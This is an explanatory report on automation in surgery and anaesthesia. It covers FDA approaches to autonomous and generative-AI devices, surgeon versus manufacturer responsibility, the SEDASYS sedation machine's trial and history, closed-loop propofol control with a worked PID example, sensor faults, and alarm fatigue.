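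The FDA scheduled its workshop on autonomous and remote robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. Workshops of this kind do not set requirements, but FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and the public to describe their experience so that the agency can better judge benefits and risks.

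An FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026 covers in more detail how autonomy might affect regulation, but only for devices that use generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, describes the paper's two scales, one running from giving information to acting fully autonomously and the other from limited to severe consequences. A health risk score is at the low end of the first scale and prescribing a drug is at the high end, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October.

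A robot like SRT-H, which generates its own instructions in words, might fall within the paper's scope, though the paper isn't written for surgical robots. If so, it would rank high on both scales. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper would treat a function under continuous clinical supervision differently from one that acts entirely alone. That distinction makes sense only if the supervisor can intervene in time, so a maker who relies on it should have to prove with surgeons that timely intervention is possible.

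The paper also proposes testing such devices somewhat like doctors, first with benchmarks and then with evidence from clinical or realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software makes decisions during real care but doesn't act on them. A surgical robot could likewise mark where it would place each clip while a surgeon operates. This would expose many bad decisions without risk to the patient, but it can't show how tissue would have responded to the robot's own movements. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything.

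### Should the supervising surgeon answer for the result?

The argument for holding the surgeon responsible is strong when the robot only copies the surgeon's movements. Intuitive has claimed that the surgeon is entirely responsible unless there is a technical failure. Attanasio and colleagues write that only two of the more than 3,000 lawsuits filed against the company up to 2016 reached trial, and they credit this approach. Settlements and weak claims probably also kept cases from going to trial.

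Much of the argument for making the surgeon answerable still holds when the robot cuts by itself. The surgeon decides that the patient needs the operation, approves the plan, checks the registration and can stop the robot. No one else in the room knows as much about the patient. Making one person answerable gives that person a reason to check carefully and the patient someone to ask when things go wrong. Yang and colleagues consider the physician still in control "to a significant extent" at levels 1 to 4.

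The objection is that surgeons lose more control than responsibility. A surgeon can't inspect the code that finds the bone, or foresee what a learned program will do with anatomy it wasn't trained on. If the robot cuts an artery in half a second, the surgeon has no real chance to prevent it with the stop button. Blaming the surgeon then protects the company that could have fixed the design. It may also encourage companies to keep a surgeon nominally in charge because that costs less than making the robot safer. SAGES, an American society of surgeons, warns in a white paper that autonomous systems could make life-threatening errors without human oversight, but adding a person who can't act in time wouldn't remove that danger.

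Lee and colleagues think leaving the final decision and the burden with the surgeon may be adequate for the robots now on the market but not for more autonomous ones. They also ask who will make sure learned software keeps performing well over the years, a job no individual surgeon can do.

It seems fairest to divide responsibility according to what each party could have known and changed. The surgeon should answer for choosing the wrong patient, skipping the registration check or ignoring visible bleeding. The manufacturer should answer for a cutter that leaves its planned path, and for errors that happen too fast for anyone to stop. The hospital should answer for letting a surgeon who isn't trained to finish the operation by hand supervise a robot. Cases will often involve more than one of these failures, so investigators need the robot to record the plan, the registration check, every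 movement, and the moment the surgeon pressed stop.

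## Automated sedation and anaesthesia

Propofol is a sedative that acts within about a minute of entering a vein. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and no drug reverses its effects. Engineers have automated its dosing in two ways. With SEDASYS, a machine for sedating patients during bowel examinations, staff chose the dose and the machine stopped the drug when the patient was in trouble. Closed-loop anaesthesia goes further by having a computer set the dose from a reading of brain activity.

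### When SEDASYS cut the drug

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, built the SEDASYS sedation machine for colonoscopy and examinations of the upper gut. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), it monitored blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. It also tested the patient's responsiveness by vibrating a handset and giving a spoken or other audible cue, after which the patient had to squeeze a switch. Moderately sedated people can still respond to such a request, so a missing response suggests that sedation is getting too deep. The machine limited dose increases according to these responses.

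| Condition | Machine's action | What staff could do |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised the oxygen flow to 8 litres a minute, and to 12 at 88% or less | Set the flow between 2 and 8 litres in advance |
| Yellow alarm, such as oxygen at 92% | Paused the propofol, then resumed at a lower rate when the alarm cleared | Give an extra dose, after a caution |
| Red alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing | Stopped the propofol | Restart it by hand after the alarm cleared, or give an extra dose after a warning |
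| Red alarm for heart rate or blood pressure | Alerted staff but kept giving the drug | Decide whether to stop it |

With this machine, staff made the final decision because low blood pressure can have causes other than too much propofol. But they could not start the continuous dose above 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, raise it twice within three minutes, or give any propofol without oxygen.

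The extra-dose button let staff treat sudden pain quickly, but it also bypassed the automatic cut-off. Its only lockout was a 90-second wait between doses, so staff could give propofol even after the patient had stopped breathing, when more was most dangerous. They used the button in 77 per cent of the trial's colonoscopies, and it delivered 27 per cent of the propofol.

### A trial of two drugs as well as two methods

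In 2007, eight centres randomly assigned 1,000 patients to SEDASYS or usual care. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the sedation under a gastroenterologist's direction. The main outcome was a low-oxygen score, calculated as the number of seconds a patient's blood oxygen was below 90 per cent multiplied by how many percentage points below it was. Twenty seconds at 85 per cent scored 100.

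| Result | SEDASYS | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average low-oxygen score, upper gut | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Colonoscopy patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% |
| Colonoscopy patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| All patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

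The difference in the colonoscopy score was statistically significant, and it remained so when the FDA left out two centres with unusually high scores. The upper-gut difference was not significant. Nobody sedated with SEDASYS died or was admitted to hospital. So few patients were sedated too deeply that chance could explain the gap, but this result worried regulators most.

The SEDASYS trial can't show how much of the benefit came from automation. SEDASYS gave propofol, while usual care meant midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid, so the trial compared different drugs as well as different ways of giving them. About as many patients stopped breathing in each group, yet fewer SEDASYS patients had low blood oxygen. The machine's automatic increases in oxygen flow may explain much of this difference. A nurse giving propofol by hand with the same oxygen would have been a fairer comparison.

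### Rejected over safety, withdrawn over sales

An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in May 2009 to approve SEDASYS with conditions. But the agency rejected it in 2010, after anaesthetists' groups had raised safety concerns, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. Propofol's label restricted it to people trained in general anaesthesia, since a patient can slip from moderate sedation into a state where someone has to keep the airway open. The FDA thought the cases of overly deep sedation did not support letting more kinds of staff give the drug, and that nobody had tested how the proposed training affected patients. It also found that extra airway training was not enough for people untrained in general anaesthesia to give propofol safely.

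Anaesthetists also stood to lose work to the machine, whose potential US market Citeline estimated at 15 million procedures. That doesn't make their objection wrong, and not all of them were opposed. *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, a review by the anaesthetist Egan, places SEDASYS within a wider trend towards more sophisticated sedation by staff who are not anaesthetists. An anaesthetists' society later developed the training course that helped to win approval.

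NS Medical Devices reported that the company obtained a new review by an independent panel. The FDA approved SEDASYS on 3 May 2013 for adults who were healthy or mildly ill. One team member had to manage the sedation and do nothing else during the procedure, and someone trained in general anaesthesia had to be on site and immediately available. To get the second restriction lifted, the company had to run two studies. In one, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would keep the restriction in place. The other, with 7,430 patients, would count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient.

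Johnson & Johnson stopped selling SEDASYS in 2016, citing poor sales. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* lists it among failed innovations and notes that such failures can have safety, quality or financial causes. The 2010 rejection was about safety and the withdrawal was commercial, but the two are connected. The machine's main selling point was propofol without an anaesthetist, yet hospitals that bought it still needed one nearby. It also offered only light to moderate sedation, while an anaesthetist could sedate a patient more deeply.

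### How a closed loop sets the dose

In closed-loop anaesthesia, electrodes on the forehead pick up the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts it into a number, most commonly the bispectral index (BIS). The BIS runs from 0, for no detectable activity, to about 100, for someone fully awake. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. A computer compares the reading with a target, often 50, and adjusts the propofol pump.

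Many controllers use a rule with three correction terms, known as PID control for proportional, integral and derivative:

rate = base rate + (P × error) + (I × accumulated error) + (D × change in error per minute)

The error is the BIS reading minus the target, so a positive error means the patient is too lightly anaesthetised. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, which corrects a dose that has been slightly wrong for a long time. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and eases off the correction as the reading approaches the target.

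In an invented example, the base rate is 100 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the designers have set P at 2, I at 0.2 and D at 1.5. The reading is 60, up from 58 a minute ago, and the accumulated error is 30 point-minutes.

| Term | Calculation | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 × (60 − 50) | +20 |
| Integral | 0.2 × 30 | +6 |
| Derivative | 1.5 × (60 − 58) | +3 |
| New rate | 100 + 20 + 6 + 3 | 129 |

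If the reading falls to 57 over the next minute, the derivative term becomes −4.5 and the rate drops to about 117, even though the reading is still above the target. This early reduction makes the controller less likely to overshoot.

Delays make overshooting a constant risk. The monitor averages several seconds of brain activity, and propofol takes a few minutes to have its full effect. A controller that doesn't account for these delays will keep adding drug before the last increase has taken full effect. CLADS, an early system described in *Robotic Anesthesia*, allowed for both delays when it changed the rate. The integral term also needs a limit, because errors can keep accumulating while the pump is at its maximum and hold the dose high after the patient no longer needs it.

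### Better control of a number

In trials, these systems usually keep BIS nearer its target than anaesthetists do by hand. *Closed-loop delivery systems versus manually controlled administration of total IV Anesthesia* (Cabrini, 2017) reports a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The typical error was 5.8 percentage points smaller with closed-loop control, or about three BIS points at a target of 50. BIS also varied less, and patients recovered sooner. They needed less propofol to fall asleep, though the total dose was about the same.

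*Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (2017) pooled 36 trials of automated systems, including some for diabetes. In the 15 trials of anaesthetic drugs, automation increased the share of time the measured value stayed in range by roughly 12 to 23 percentage points, though results varied widely between trials. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann were more cautious in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, calling the technology a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit. In their meta-analysis, patients recovered from propofol 1.3 minutes sooner with automation, but the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for most outcomes.

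Automated control also did better than manual control in individual trials. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, a system that controls a sedative, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant together kept all three adequate for 87 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent by hand. The gain was smaller in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, where the bispectral index was in range for about 80 per cent of the time with the closed loop and 74 per cent without it.

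Most of these outcomes favour the machine by design. The controller's only task is to hold BIS near the target, whereas an anaesthetist also considers blood pressure, the surgery and the patient's age, and may have a good reason to accept a reading of 38. A trial that measures success with the controller's own sensor also can't detect errors in that sensor. Trials need far more people to measure outcomes that matter more to patients, such as waking during surgery or confusion afterwards. A 2026 meta-analysis that the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation summarises in *Closed loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia* covered 17 trials with 1,898 patients. If about half had automated anaesthesia and none of them suffered a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be about 1 in 300.

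Recent trials have extended automation to other drugs. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a 2025 trial during burn surgery, patients received less of the painkiller when software adjusted the dose than under manual control, and their blood pressure and heart rate were steadier. Clinicians interrupted automatic control in nine patients, 35 per cent of the automated group, to give an extra dose. The software had not malfunctioned, but the clinicians thought these patients needed more of the drug. Part of the good result is therefore due to their supervision.

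*The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, also from 2025, added automated fluid infusion for patients whose anaesthetic drugs were already controlled by AsisTIVA, a Japanese closed-loop system. Systems that adjust blood-pressure drugs are at an earlier stage. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a meta-analysis from July 2026, found six usable trials with only 215 patients.

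### When the controller believes a bad reading

A closed loop can give the wrong dose even when its software works correctly. BIS is estimated from weak electrical signals, and surgical equipment, movement and other drugs can distort it. If a fault holds the reading at 70 while the patient is properly anaesthetised, the controller in the example calculates a steady error of 20. It adds 40 to the rate at once and another 4 every minute. After ten minutes the rate is 180 instead of 100, and the patient's blood pressure may be dangerously low.

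A falsely low bispectral index (BIS) reading can leave the patient awake. Muscle relaxants can cause one by removing the forehead muscle activity that contributes to the signal. In 2015, Peter Schuller and colleagues gave relaxants to ten volunteers who had received no anaesthetic, and BIS fell as low as 44 while they were fully conscious. A controller with a target of 50 would reduce the propofol in response, and a paralysed patient can't move or speak to show that they are awake.

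When a BIS reading is wrong, the controller's response can still look reasonable on the screen, because the anaesthetist sees a high BIS with a rising dose, or a low BIS with a falling one. The same problem occurs in a nuclear plant when one faulty sensor feeds both a controller and a display. To catch the fault, someone has to compare the reading with independent evidence, such as blood pressure, heart rate, the dose already given and what the surgeon is doing. A controller can make some of these checks itself, such as rejecting a noisy signal or treating a reading as probably faulty if it does not respond to a large increase in dose.

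### What the FDA asks of closed-loop devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust a treatment automatically from measurements of the patient. It is guidance, so manufacturers may use another approach that meets the law. FDA recommends that they assess how well the sensor's reading represents the condition they want to control, including when other drugs, movement or electrical surgical tools interfere. A sensor accurate enough for a monitor that a person reads may not be accurate enough to control a pump.

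The guidance suggests limits on the dose, on how fast it can change, and on the total given over time, including drug that has yet to take effect. In the stuck-reading example, a maximum rate of 150 would stop the increase after two and a half minutes. The limit would not reveal the fault, and it can't prevent an underdose. The device should therefore also alert the anaesthetist when it has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

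When the device detects a fault it can't resolve, it should enter a fallback mode. In the FDA's example, a sensor is disconnected and the pump continues at a preset rate. SEDASYS stopped the drug instead. Each choice suits its setting, because a lightly sedated patient who stops breathing needs less propofol, while a patient in the middle of an operation could wake if the pump stopped.

When automatic control ends, the device should announce the change and the reason for it. It should also show how much drug it has given, the recent history of vital signs, and how to fix the problem. Without this information, the anaesthetist has to reconstruct the last half hour before choosing a dose. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the anaesthetist to enter any drugs given in the meantime, because otherwise it could underestimate the amount of drug in the body and give too much.

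Manufacturers should test whether people trained like ordinary users can take over from each fallback mode that depends on the user. If the instructions rely on a person noticing danger and stepping in, the manufacturer should supply test results showing that people do so. The FDA suggests designing the tests to reveal complacency and automation bias, and says a simulator may not be enough because some errors appear only in real use. It also suggests letting trainees experience failures of the automation and its alarms. Manufacturers have to consider reaction time, but the guidance sets no minimum. A useful test would give the controller a believable false reading, without triggering an alarm, and measure how long the anaesthetist took to notice.

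### Alarms in the operating room

The FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment. Like the industrial standards, it ranks alarms by severity and urgency.

| Possible harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
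| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

A high-priority alarm has a flashing red light and a burst of ten pulses of sound, while a medium-priority one has a flashing yellow light and three pulses. In 2011, Schmid and colleagues reported 8,975 alarms during 25 heart operations, or about 1.2 a minute. Roughly 80 per cent led to no treatment, though some of those were true alarms about something the anaesthetist already knew or had caused. The average rate over whole operations was above the ten alarms in ten minutes that count as an alarm flood in a refinery.

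People who hear so many unhelpful alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Görges and colleagues observed 1,214 intensive care alarms in 2009 and found that staff ignored 41 per cent and responded to another 36 per cent without effect. They calculated that a 19-second delay before sounding an alarm would have removed about two-thirds of the ignored and ineffective ones, because many problems corrected themselves. As in a refinery, a delay is suitable only when staff would still have enough time to respond.

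Adjusting alarm limits to the patient also helps. In a before-and-after comparison on one hospital unit, Graham and Cvach reported in 2010 that critical alarms fell by 43 per cent after staff revised the default settings and nurses learned to adapt them. The evidence that such changes reduce noise is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent injuries.

Closed-loop control can also reduce alarms by hiding the problem that would have caused them. The FDA warns that a device may keep a reading steady while the patient gets worse. If a patient is bleeding internally, for example, a pump that controls blood pressure can keep it normal by giving more and more of a drug that narrows the vessels. The pressure alarm never sounds, so the device needs an alarm for the rising dose.
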